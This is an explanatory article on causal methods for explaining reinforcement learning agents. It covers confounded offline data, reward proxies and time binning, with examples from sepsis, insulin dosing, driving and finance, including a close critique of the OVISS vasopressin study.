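# Causal explanation of reinforcement learning agents in healthcare, transport and finance

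## Reinforcement learning and causal models: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions using the rewards that follow them. Such an agent might recommend drug doses in intensive care, decide when a car changes lane, or break a large share order into smaller trades. Its developers choose a numerical reward for an outcome such as survival, a safe arrival or profit, rather than specifying the right decision for every situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can. In most current systems, the resulting decision rule is stored in a neural network, and a doctor or passenger can learn almost nothing about why the agent acted as it did by inspecting the network's numbers.

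Causal explanation treats an agent's decision as an event with causes. It looks for the facts that, had they been different, would have changed what the agent did or what happened afterwards. It draws on the mathematics of sequential decisions and the mathematics of cause and effect, which developed separately, and on work in philosophy and psychology about what people want when they ask "why?".

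### States, rewards and values

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes an MDP as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states. A state $s$ describes the situation the agent acts on, and each variable in it, such as blood pressure or the distance to the car ahead, is a state factor. $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

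The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state. To compare actions one needs more than the next reward, so the theory defines a value, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from some point on. $V(s)$ is the value of a state. $Q(s,a)$, the Q-value, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, which an asterisk marks, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

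$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum runs over every possible next state $s'$, weighted by its probability, and the maximum is taken over the actions $a'$ available there. The value of a state is $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, and the optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the equation is useful because it reduces a sum of infinitely many future rewards to a relation between one step and the next. An algorithm can start from a poor guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

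In an example with invented numbers and $\gamma = 0.9$, a patient's blood pressure is falling and the agent must either wait or give an invasive drug. Waiting earns a reward of 1, because it spares the patient the drug, and leads to a state worth 2, so its Q-value is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. Giving the drug earns a reward of $-1$ and leads to a state worth 5, so its Q-value is $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$. The optimal policy gives the drug, even though waiting earns a higher immediate reward.

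### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

A classifier maps one input to one label, such as a chest X-ray to "pneumonia". An agent's network also maps one input, the state, to one output, the action. Researchers have therefore reused tools built for classifiers, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, accept that this works technically but argue that it leaves out much of what influences an agent's actions.

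The blood-pressure example supports them. A tool that scores state factors would correctly report that low blood pressure drove the choice. But if the blood pressure stays the same and the drug's penalty rises from 1 to 3, the drug's Q-value drops to 1.5 and the agent waits. If the penalty stays at 1 but the value of the state that follows the drug falls from 5 to 4, the Q-value drops to 2.6 and the agent again waits. The agent therefore chose the drug partly because of the present state, partly because of the reward the developers set, and partly because of later effects, but scores for state factors cover only the first of these.

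Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the same spread of reasons with an agent on a grid that must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, where crossing ice sometimes brings a large penalty. The agent might move right for any or all of these reasons: it picked up the blue key earlier, the blue lock is many steps away in that direction, or its reward favours speed over safety. Strictly, an MDP policy depends only on the present state, so the earlier pick-up matters only through the key the agent now holds. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) takes up questions such as why Mario, in the video game, jumped on an enemy. Because the reasons for an action can lie in the future as well as the past, it adds an anticipatory form of explanation to the usual backward-looking one.

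An agent that computes Q-values has an explicit estimate of the future reward from each action. Other training methods adjust the action probabilities directly, and the resulting network may contain no forecast, even though later rewards shaped it during training. A claim that such an agent expects certain effects therefore needs separate evidence.

Explanations can also be built-in or post-hoc. A built-in, or intrinsic, explanation comes from a policy that people can read, such as a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the policy unchanged. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers both kinds across more than 250 papers. Both kinds have drawbacks. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision tree that researchers trained to imitate a network playing a Mario benchmark. Deeper trees earned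 more reward, but their decision paths were longer and harder to follow, and the tree still fell short of the network. People can read the tree directly, but it is a post-hoc explanation of the network, and it is wrong about the network wherever the two disagree.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Changing one number in the Bellman equation and recomputing is already a small causal experiment. A structural causal model, or SCM, makes such experiments possible for anything with variables in it, including patients and traffic. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use the definition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has four parts: background variables $U$, which come from outside the model and which the agent usually cannot observe; variables $V$ inside the model; one function for each inside variable; and a probability distribution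 over the background variables. Each function has the form

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the inside variables that act directly on $v_i$, and $u_i$ for the background variables that do. The arrow matters. Changing something on the right changes $v_i$, but forcing a new value on $v_i$ leaves the right-hand side as it was.

Their medical example has three variables: age, treatment and recovery. Age, $U$, is spread evenly between 0 (youngest) and 1 (oldest). The physician gives treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients, those with $U \ge 0.8$, and treatment B to everyone else. A patient on A recovers if $U < 0.4$. The threshold for B is lower by an adjustable amount. If that amount is 0.1, a patient on B recovers if $U < 0.3$. Treatment A is then better, because it cures everyone B would cure and also patients with $0.3 \le U < 0.4$.

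Now suppose that an analyst has only the clinic's records, and privacy rules hide the patients' ages. Observing means reading the recovery rate for each treatment from those records. None of the patients on A recovered, because all of them are old. Of those on B, $0.3/0.8$, or 37.5 per cent, recovered, so B looks better in the records even though it is the worse treatment.

Intervening means setting the treatment regardless of what the physician would have chosen. In the model, this replaces the physician's rule with "treatment = A" and leaves everything else unchanged, which Pearl writes as $do(A)$. Under $do(A)$, 40 per cent of all patients recover, compared with 30 per cent under $do(B)$, so the ranking is reversed.

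A counterfactual concerns patients for whom something has already happened. For example, we can ask what share of the patients who received B and did not recover would have recovered on A. Their ages must lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and A cures those below 0.4, so the share is 0.1 out of 0.5, or 20 per cent. Treatment A therefore has recovery rates of 0, 40 and 20 per cent, which are correct answers to three different questions. Bareinboim and colleagues work out another counterfactual from the same model: B would have saved none of the patients who received A and died. The records alone suggest the opposite, because they show a recovery rate of 37.5 per cent for B.

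The culprit in this example is age, which influences both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the general case for an agent's reward $R$ and a hidden confounder $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s)$$

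The two lines differ only in the last factor. Observing an action gives information about $u$, just as treatment A indicated that the patient was old, but imposing the action gives none. Their own example is a doctor who treats aggressively when they sense that an illness is severe, so aggressive treatment is associated with bad outcomes even where it helps.

This matters a great deal for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from records of other people's decisions and never tries an action itself. Bareinboim and colleagues show the effect in an MDP of a store where hidden operating errors influence both the manager's orders and the day's profit. Recorded profit averages 0.1 on days when the store is empty and the manager orders nothing, but imposing the same action in the same state would yield 0.82. An MDP could use either number, and its notation doesn't show which.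 An agent trained on the clinic's records with age missing would prefer B. The explanation "it chose B because B had the higher expected recovery" would correctly describe the agent, but choosing B would be bad medicine.

### How to calculate a counterfactual

The 20 per cent figure came from a procedure with three steps, which *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) sets out under their usual names:

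1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what actually happened. Treatment B and no recovery put $U$ between 0.3 and 0.8.
2. Action: change the variable in question and cut it loose from its usual causes. The treatment becomes A.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the inferred background factors. One patient in five now recovers.

Abduction distinguishes a counterfactual from an ordinary intervention. Without it, the calculation averages over all patients and gives 40 per cent, which is the figure for the clinic's whole population. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) makes the more general point that counterfactual reasoning reduces to reasoning about interventions when there are no hidden factors to infer.

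The same holds for driving. "What if I brake hard now?" is a question about an intervention. "Was it the hard braking that prevented the accident?" is a counterfactual about a particular stretch of road and the other drivers on it. In the notation of *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), we first infer the state of the world $w$ from the history $H$ and from what followed, $F^+$, a step called abduction. We then substitute the alternative action $a'$ and compute the new outcome as $G(w, a')$, where the mechanism $G$ maps a world and an action to an outcome. A simulator that only generates a plausible video of the car not braking may also change what a nearby cyclist was doing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls rollouts without a sound abduction step "conditional generation with causal language attached".

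Abduction is also the hardest step to compute, because it runs the model backwards from results to causes. It requires a model, which the clinic example supplied as equations but a hospital would have to infer from its records. Several models that fit those records equally well can give different counterfactual answers.

### From a why-question to an answer

Even with a correct causal model, someone explaining an event must choose which of its many causes to mention. People who ask why something happened nearly always have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event the fact and the alternative the foil. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a burnt barn. "Because there was oxygen in it" is a true but useless answer to "why did my barn catch fire?", since the barns that did not burn had oxygen too. The owner wants a cause that was absent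 from the other barns, such as a lit cigarette in the hay.

The answer to a why-question depends on the foil. An answer to "Why the drug rather than waiting?" would cite the patient's falling blood pressure and the better state expected afterwards. An answer to "Why this drug rather than a cheaper one?" might not mention blood pressure, because both drugs raise it. Comparing what happened with what did not seems to be a basic habit of thought. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate. Their gaze followed the path the second ball would have taken if the two had not collided.

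In much of the machine-learning literature, a "counterfactual explanation" is a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, a loan applicant would have been approved with a higher income. A contrastive explanation instead explains the difference between the fact and the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that authors often conflate the two, and notes that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outputs. Neither is quite the same as a counterfactual in an SCM, which also holds the background factors of the case fixed.

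Miller divides explanation into finding the causes of an event, selecting a few of them, and conveying those to someone. Adding the choice of question as the first step makes four steps.

The first step is to establish which fact needs explaining and which alternative, or foil, to contrast it with. Software often skips this step and answers a question the user didn't ask. The second step is to find the causes, the facts whose change would have turned the fact into the foil. Joseph Halpern and Pearl gave a formal test for such "actual causes", and a related score, responsibility, ranks them. There are usually far more causes than people want to hear about, so the third step is to select among them. According to Miller, people expect one or two causes, and their choice follows known biases, such as a preference for the abnormal over the routine. The last step is to present the selected causes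 in a way that takes account of what the listener already believes. Miller adds that citing a probability persuades people less than naming a cause.

A chart that scores forty state factors by importance belongs to the second step. Even if the chart is accurate, the reader still has to choose the foil, select the relevant factors and word the explanation.

### Three different things to explain

Suppose the agent gives the drug and the patient dies the next day. The question "Why did this happen?" can mean at least three things, and each requires a different causal model.

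When the question is why the policy chose the drug, the causes are the inputs to the agent's decision: state factors, the reward, and the values of later states. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) builds an SCM of the computation that solves the MDP, with the chosen action as its final variable. This SCM represents the patient's body only as the MDP describes it.

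The family more likely wants to know why the patient died, and the agent's action is only one possible cause. An internal bleed that no state factor recorded might fully explain the death but have played no part in the choice of drug. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses the related problem of identifying which decisions, by which of several agents, were critical to an outcome.

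A developer may ask why training produced a policy that gives the drug in such states. Here the policy is the effect, and its causes are the training records, the reward function and the algorithm. The reward may have penalized the drug too little, or the records may have come from doctors who gave it to patients they already knew would survive.

It is easy to answer the wrong one of these questions well. For example, a saliency map of the dosing decision doesn't explain the death to the family, and the developer can't work out what to retrain from a correct account of the death. Research effort is also very uneven across the questions. Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and counted 192 papers that explain a policy as a whole, 105 that explain single actions, 17 on how learning produced the policy, and 11 on which steps of an episode were critical to its outcome.

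Some complaints concern a pattern of decisions rather than any single one. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that works well except that it answers a tenth of all requests with "The Final Countdown". The song is a defensible choice each time, so only its frequency needs explaining, and seeing that requires looking at the policy across many requests.

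## Uses in healthcare, transport and finance, and the problems of trust and bias

The need for an explanation grows with an agent's authority. An agent that steers a driverless car needs more explanation than one that suggests a dose to a doctor who is free to ignore it. It also matters whether the agent is in use. Many published agents have never been used to treat a patient or place a trade, and their reported successes are estimates from old records.

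### Healthcare: many policies, few trials

Almost all work on reinforcement learning in medicine is still research. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their policy prospectively on people, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical data. Müller and David (2025), writing for the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, call the use of AI algorithms in everyday practice "exceedingly limited", mainly because processing bedside data in real time is difficult and costly.

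Insulin dosing is one of the few uses to have reached patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* includes a trial in 16 patients, whose average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L with no severe low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the agent from ordinary hospital care. A newer system, GLUCOSE, recommends insulin doses after heart surgery. In internal tests, *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports an estimated reward of 0.0 for its policy and −1.29 for clinicians. In external data the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, a much smaller advantage. Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* describes GLUCOSE as a system whose advice doctors may overrule, with clinical trials and routine use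 still to come.

Agents for managing ventilation and sepsis drugs are further from clinical use. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes EZ-Vent, an agent that recommends air pressure, breath volume and oxygen level for patients on ventilators. Its developers used more than 26,000 cases, but the evidence of benefit comes from a retrospective simulation on patient records. In August 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues published a steroid-dosing policy in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, and the evidence for it is also retrospective. Some policies would also be awkward to follow. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) designed a policy for dosing two vasopressors in response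 to practitioners' complaints about dosing advice they could not carry out.

Adaptive health messages are the exception, because a badly timed message does little harm and researchers can experiment freely. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) credits HeartSteps, research on phone prompts for physical activity, with helping to establish the micro-randomised trial. In such a trial, software randomises each participant anew every time a message could go out. The agent acts without a clinician's approval, and the trial gives evidence of a message's effect. But the outcome measured is usually a short-term behaviour such as walking, which may not lead to better long-term health.

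### Transport and finance: more authority, less disclosure

A driving planner, the software that chooses a car's manoeuvres, makes decisions too many times a second for a passenger to review each one. In 2022 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a planner that learned from more than 100,000 miles of city driving by combining imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning. In the hardest test scenarios, it failed over 38 per cent less often than a planner that only imitated. The tests took place in simulation. Companies disclose too little about their current planners for outsiders to tell how much of a car's behaviour on the road comes from reinforcement learning.

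Reinforcement learning agents that set the length of green lights have done well in simulated road networks, but most adaptive traffic signals on real streets still use optimisation rules that engineers wrote by hand.

The clearest commercial use in finance is order execution. A client decides what to buy or sell, and the agent decides how to split the order and when to send each piece. The Royal Bank of Canada launched such a system, Aiden, in 2020. Portfolio agents would decide what to hold, but published tests of them mostly replay past prices and usually leave out how other traders would have reacted to the agent's orders. Research on agents that set credit limits also relies mainly on past accounts and simulated customers.

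An older example of real use is a debt collection system that New York State's tax department developed with IBM and introduced at the end of 2009. It used reinforcement learning to recommend the next step against each late payer, within legal and staffing limits. Collections rose by $83 million, or 8 per cent, from 2009 to 2010. The economy was recovering at the same time, so this comparison, like the insulin trial without a control group, can't show how much of the change was due to the system.

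### The AI Clinician and its critics

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is the most studied medical case and the one where researchers have argued most about the evidence. In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that the patient needs vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for dosing vasopressors and intravenous fluids. They concluded from hospital records that the treatments it selected were on average better than those of human clinicians.

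Researchers then disputed whether records could support such a claim. Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's authors, published guidelines in 2019. According to Zhao's summary, researchers should justify their states, actions, time steps and outcomes clinically before comparing algorithms. They should also check whether the records contain enough examples of the actions a policy recommends. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, returned to the sepsis problem with standardised rewards and several evaluation methods. Luo argues for comparing every new policy with simple rules and ordinary supervised learning, and for identifying the patients who might benefit most.

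### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Doctors treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has settled when to add it. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make this decision, using the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the agent received 14 measurements and chose whether to start vasopressin, but not the dose.

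In the external data, the agent's rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, whereas only 31 per cent received it. The rule would have started the drug a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock rather than 5, and when the norepinephrine dose was about half as high. The researchers compared hours in which the doctors' action matched the rule with hours in which it did not, and reweighted the records to adjust for measured differences between patients. The adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when the doctors' action matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

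This is an association between survival and agreement with the rule, which none of the doctors had seen. The odds ratio measures how patients fared when their doctors' decisions happened to match the rule, although *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes the result as a projected fall in mortality if the model had guided treatment. The agreement was not random. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could improve survival by itself. The records also lacked the source of the infection and how long it took to control that source.

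How strong would a hidden factor have to be to explain the result away? The E-value answers this with a formula:

$$E = r + \sqrt{r(r-1)}$$

Here $r$ is the risk ratio, or its reciprocal if the ratio is below 1. When deaths are common, a standard approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio, so 0.81 becomes 0.9 and $r = 1/0.9 = 1.11$. This gives $E = 1.46$, the figure in the study. To explain away the result, a hidden factor would need risk ratios of at least 1.46 with both agreement and death, after adjustment for everything the study measured. That is not very strong for an intensive care unit, where the doctor at the bedside can see much that the record leaves out. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives only about 1.27, and a hidden factor of that strength could leave a result compatible with no effect.

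In one check that supported the study, agreement with the rule was not significantly associated with whether a death fell in an odd or even hour, which treatment should not affect. But the mortality result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.

Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians, but does show that outcomes are better with earlier vasopressin. She is right on the first point, but the second goes too far, because the same hidden differences could explain the better outcomes. Kalimouttou and colleagues ask for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. A University of Aberdeen page describes one relevant trial, VASSPR, which randomises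 groups of patients to a lower or higher threshold for adding vasopressin. It can show whether a lower threshold helps, but it does not test the OVISS rule.

### How confounded records mislead a policy and its evaluation

The hidden differences in OVISS are a case of confounding, which the clinic example in the background section illustrated for a single treatment. Confounding does more harm in offline reinforcement learning because the policy is usually trained and tested on the same records.

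Suppose that 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that 500 are severely ill and 500 mildly ill. They treat 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones. Treatment cuts the risk of death from 60 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones, so it helps everybody. (The numbers are invented.)

Of the 500 treated patients, 165 (33 per cent) die, compared with 100 (20 per cent) of the 500 untreated patients. An agent trained only on the records will estimate that treatment raises mortality and will learn to withhold it. If a hospital adopted this policy, 350 of every 1,000 such patients would die, compared with 225 if it treated them all.

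One would hope that a test before adoption would catch the mistake. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from decisions made under an old one, and a common method is weighted importance sampling:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$G_i$ is the total reward that followed in case $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is an estimate of how often the doctors chose each action in each state. Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's choices get more weight. Under "never treat", a treated patient has weight 0 and an untreated one has weight $1/0.5 = 2$. The weighted death rate is therefore 20 per cent, but the true rate would be 35 per cent. Both the policy and its evaluation are based on the false assumption that the untreated patients were typical.

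Long sequences of decisions add a statistical problem. If the doctors agree with a fixed policy half the time at each step, only about one patient in 1,024 will match it for ten steps, and the estimate depends on those few. In OVISS, the rule and the doctors both chose vasopressin at some point for 2,362 patients, but for only 14 per cent of them in the same hour. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critique on an intensive-care review site, adds that weighted importance sampling gives little weight to cases where the agent and the doctors disagree. Those are probably the difficult cases, where advice would matter most. (Its author, Hrishee Vaidya, later co-wrote the study by Frost and colleagues, so the two are not independent critics.)

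Other estimators fit a model that predicts the reward from each state and action. Their estimates vary less from sample to sample but are inaccurate if the model is wrong. "Doubly robust" estimators combine the two approaches. Zhao recommends reporting several estimators and treating agreement among them as a useful diagnostic, but all of them are limited by what the recorded state includes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that these sepsis models assume no unmeasured confounding, which is "rarely true", and recommends treating most algorithms' outputs as hypotheses rather than prescriptions.

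### Rewards that stand in for the real aim

Complete records would not help an agent whose reward measures the wrong thing. In OVISS the agent lost 20 points if the patient died and gained 1 point for each hour survived, plus further points for improvements such as a lower organ-failure score or lower lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, and a patient who dies there after 44 hours also earns 24 (44 minus 20). Leaving aside the other points and discounting, the agent therefore has no reason to prefer the first outcome.

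The critique also objects that the reward depends on what happens several hours later, which may count some improvements twice because the Q-value already includes future rewards. A doctor might defend any one of these weights, but the mortality result no longer held when the weights changed. If a small adjustment to the reward changes the policy qualitatively, Zhao would take that as evidence that the problem is badly specified. Zhao also gives the simpler examples of a reward for short hospital stays, which can encourage early discharge, and a reward for taking medicine, which can be earned even if the medicine doesn't help. Absolute prohibitions shouldn't be written into the reward as large penalties, because an agent can accept a penalty in exchange for enough reward elsewhere.

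A debt-collection agent could go wrong in a similar way. If its reward is the money recovered this quarter, it might learn to press hardest on people who will borrow elsewhere to pay. The lender would recover more money, but these customers would end up further in debt.

A proxy can also bias a policy against a group. Some widely used health risk scores predicted a patient's future cost as a proxy for medical need. Where hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the scores rated the Black patients as less in need. An agent with a cost-based reward would make the same error, and explaining that it chose the action with the highest expected value would be true but would not reveal the error. Testing for such effects requires asking causal questions about the policy.

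### Time steps that reverse cause and effect

Nurses and doctors act when something happens, but most training algorithms are designed for decisions at regular intervals. Researchers therefore usually divide patient records into equal blocks of time, known as bins, and average the data in each. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data in this or a similar way. Four-hour bins are standard in sepsis research.

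Suppose a patient's blood glucose jumps at 12:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 12:24. With bins from 8 to 12 and from 12 to 4, the recommended method pairs each action with the measurements from the previous bin, so the nurse appears to have raised the insulin in response to normal morning readings. The 12:10 jump is averaged into the afternoon bin and appears to come after the insulin. An agent could learn from such data that insulin raises glucose.

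Grouping real patient records into time bins often reverses the apparent order of a measurement and the treatment change it prompted. Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin and looked for glucose readings that had prompted a change of dose. The median delay before the change was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Binning reversed the apparent order of more than 70 per cent of these pairs, and wider bins reversed more. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

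The researchers then measured the effect on agents, using 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept for preclinical tests. They generated records with irregular gaps between decisions and trained three algorithms on the original and resampled versions. Every agent trained on four-hour bins did worse than the policy that produced the records, and up to 60 per cent worse than agents trained on the original timings. Yet off-policy evaluation on the binned records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. A hospital relying on that estimate could trial a policy worse than its current care.

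The gaps in the simulator were random, whereas real staff respond faster when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the loss may differ in hospitals. There is also no single correct bin width. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that policies with one- and two-hour steps did best overall, but the pattern varied with the training method. Frost and colleagues prefer to keep the original timings and use a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the MDP that lets the time between decisions vary.

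### Decisions that remove their own evidence

The faults described so far are in the records or the reward before the agent acts, but once a policy is in use, it also influences the records that will train its successor. Zhao warns that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the observed benefit to that group, and so appear to justify giving it even less.

The agent doesn't need a false belief about the group for this to happen. Suppose a lender has raised the credit limit of 900 customers from one area and 20 from another, and 90 per cent of each group repaid. The lender cautiously raises limits only where the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is above 85 per cent. For the 900 customers the lower end is about 88 per cent, so others from their area get increases. For the 20 it is about 77 per cent, and customers from their area get none. The two groups repaid equally well,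 but the lender will now learn more about the first and nothing about the second. If race or income differs between the areas, the caution becomes a form of discrimination. (These numbers are invented too.)

Several offline reinforcement learning algorithms lower the estimated value of actions that have little support in the records. This prevents reckless recommendations but can also preserve past neglect, for example in who receives a screening appointment or a follow-up call from a clinic.

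Small groups also make bias hard to rule out. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant differences in their rule's recommendations by sex, race or age, but their training data included only 342 Black patients, and for 45 per cent of patients the recorded race was "other" or unknown. Zhao cautions that a noisy estimate showing no difference between groups is not evidence that the effects are equal.

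### When trial and error avoids confounding

An agent that tries actions for itself can escape some of these problems. Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, give a precise condition. It concerns the behaviour policy, meaning whatever chose the actions in the training data. If the learning agent observes everything that the behaviour policy used, then

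$$P(r \mid s, do(a)) = P(r \mid s, a)$$

and ordinary averages from the data are correct estimates of what actions cause. The reason is that a confounder must influence the action. An agent exploring on its own chooses actions from what it observes, perhaps with some added randomness, so nothing hidden from it can influence both its choice and the reward.

Logged data can also meet the condition. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned from the games of human masters, who had no private information about the position because both players in Go see the whole board. Medical records usually don't meet the condition, because the agent has only the chart, while the doctor could also observe the patient.

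Many driving logs leave out information that the drivers acted on. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of an agent that learns from human drivers but receives only the positions and speeds of nearby cars, while the humans also reacted to the brake lights of the car ahead. A lit brake light makes the driver more likely to slow down and also signals a greater danger of collision, so slowing down can look more dangerous in the logs than it is. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) considers human drivers with a wider field of vision than the robot's camera. The robot would eventually learn the right effects from enough driving of its own. The paper gives a method for combining the logs with a smaller amount of the robot's own experience, and proves that the method remains correct even when the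 drivers used information hidden from the robot.

Trial and error also has limits. An agent trained in a simulator learns how its actions affect simulated traffic or traders, which may differ from real ones. An agent can also learn to pursue a bad reward more efficiently. Schulte and Poupart show that even an agent that learned entirely from its own actions needs a causal model to answer a counterfactual question about a known outcome, such as whether a player who passed and failed to score would have scored with a shot. A family might ask the same kind of question about whether a patient who died would have lived on another drug.

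### The evidence ladder

For ethical reasons, healthcare researchers usually cannot experiment freely with treatments, so Zhao proposes an "evidence ladder" of six rungs between a policy on paper and a trustworthy intervention. The higher rungs depend on the lower ones but do not replace them. The table applies the ladder to OVISS, using the findings above.

| Rung | Question | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
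| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | A clear choice, but no doses, and a debatable reward |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Important facts missing; E-value of 1.46 |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Higher estimated reward; odds ratio for death of 0.81 |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Consistent across external datasets; not significant with two-hour steps or equal reward weights |
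| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Not attempted |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Not applicable yet |

A hospital can begin a prospective study without a randomised trial by first running the policy without showing anyone its recommendations, and then showing them to a few clinicians who may overrule them. Once clinicians see the recommendations, the study tests the clinicians and the software together, and the result depends on how often the clinicians accept the advice. Zhao wants hospitals to monitor outcomes, subgroups and overrides after launch, and to withdraw or re-examine the policy if conditions change.

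Explanations have only a small place on this ladder. Zhao allows that they may help people review a decision, but warns that a plausible post-hoc explanation may not reflect how the agent made it. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues went further in a 2021 article on the "false hope" of current explanation methods in healthcare, arguing for rigorous validation instead. OVISS illustrates their point. Its researchers calculated Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, and found that the rule depended most on the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. These are all sensible things to consider, so a doctor might trust the rule more after seeing the list, but the list contains no information about whether earlier vasopressin saves lives.

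There is a strong case for putting trials first when judging whether a policy is beneficial, because a trial can show that it works even if nobody understands it, as has happened with many drugs. But trial results are averages, and they don't explain why the agent chose one drug over another for a particular patient, or which part of the reward a developer should repair. Explanations can also help decide which policies deserve a trial. A doctor who learned that an agent withheld a drug because treated patients had died more often would have good reason to suspect confounding. The SEP-1 review therefore calls for both a rationale and prospective evaluation before these models guide treatment.

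According to *Transforming sepsis management*, prospective trials support fewer than 10 per cent of the medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Yet such trials are feasible even for drug dosing. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* describes one that randomly assigned patients with type 2 diabetes to receive insulin doses guided by an AI system or set by physicians.

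## Who can ask for an explanation, and what the law requires

Patients and people refused a loan cannot inspect an agent's code, training data and reward as the engineers who built it can, so they depend on what someone is willing or obliged to tell them. The table groups the people who ask for explanations by whether their question is about the action, the outcome or the training.

| Asker | Typical question | What needs explaining |
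|---|---|---|
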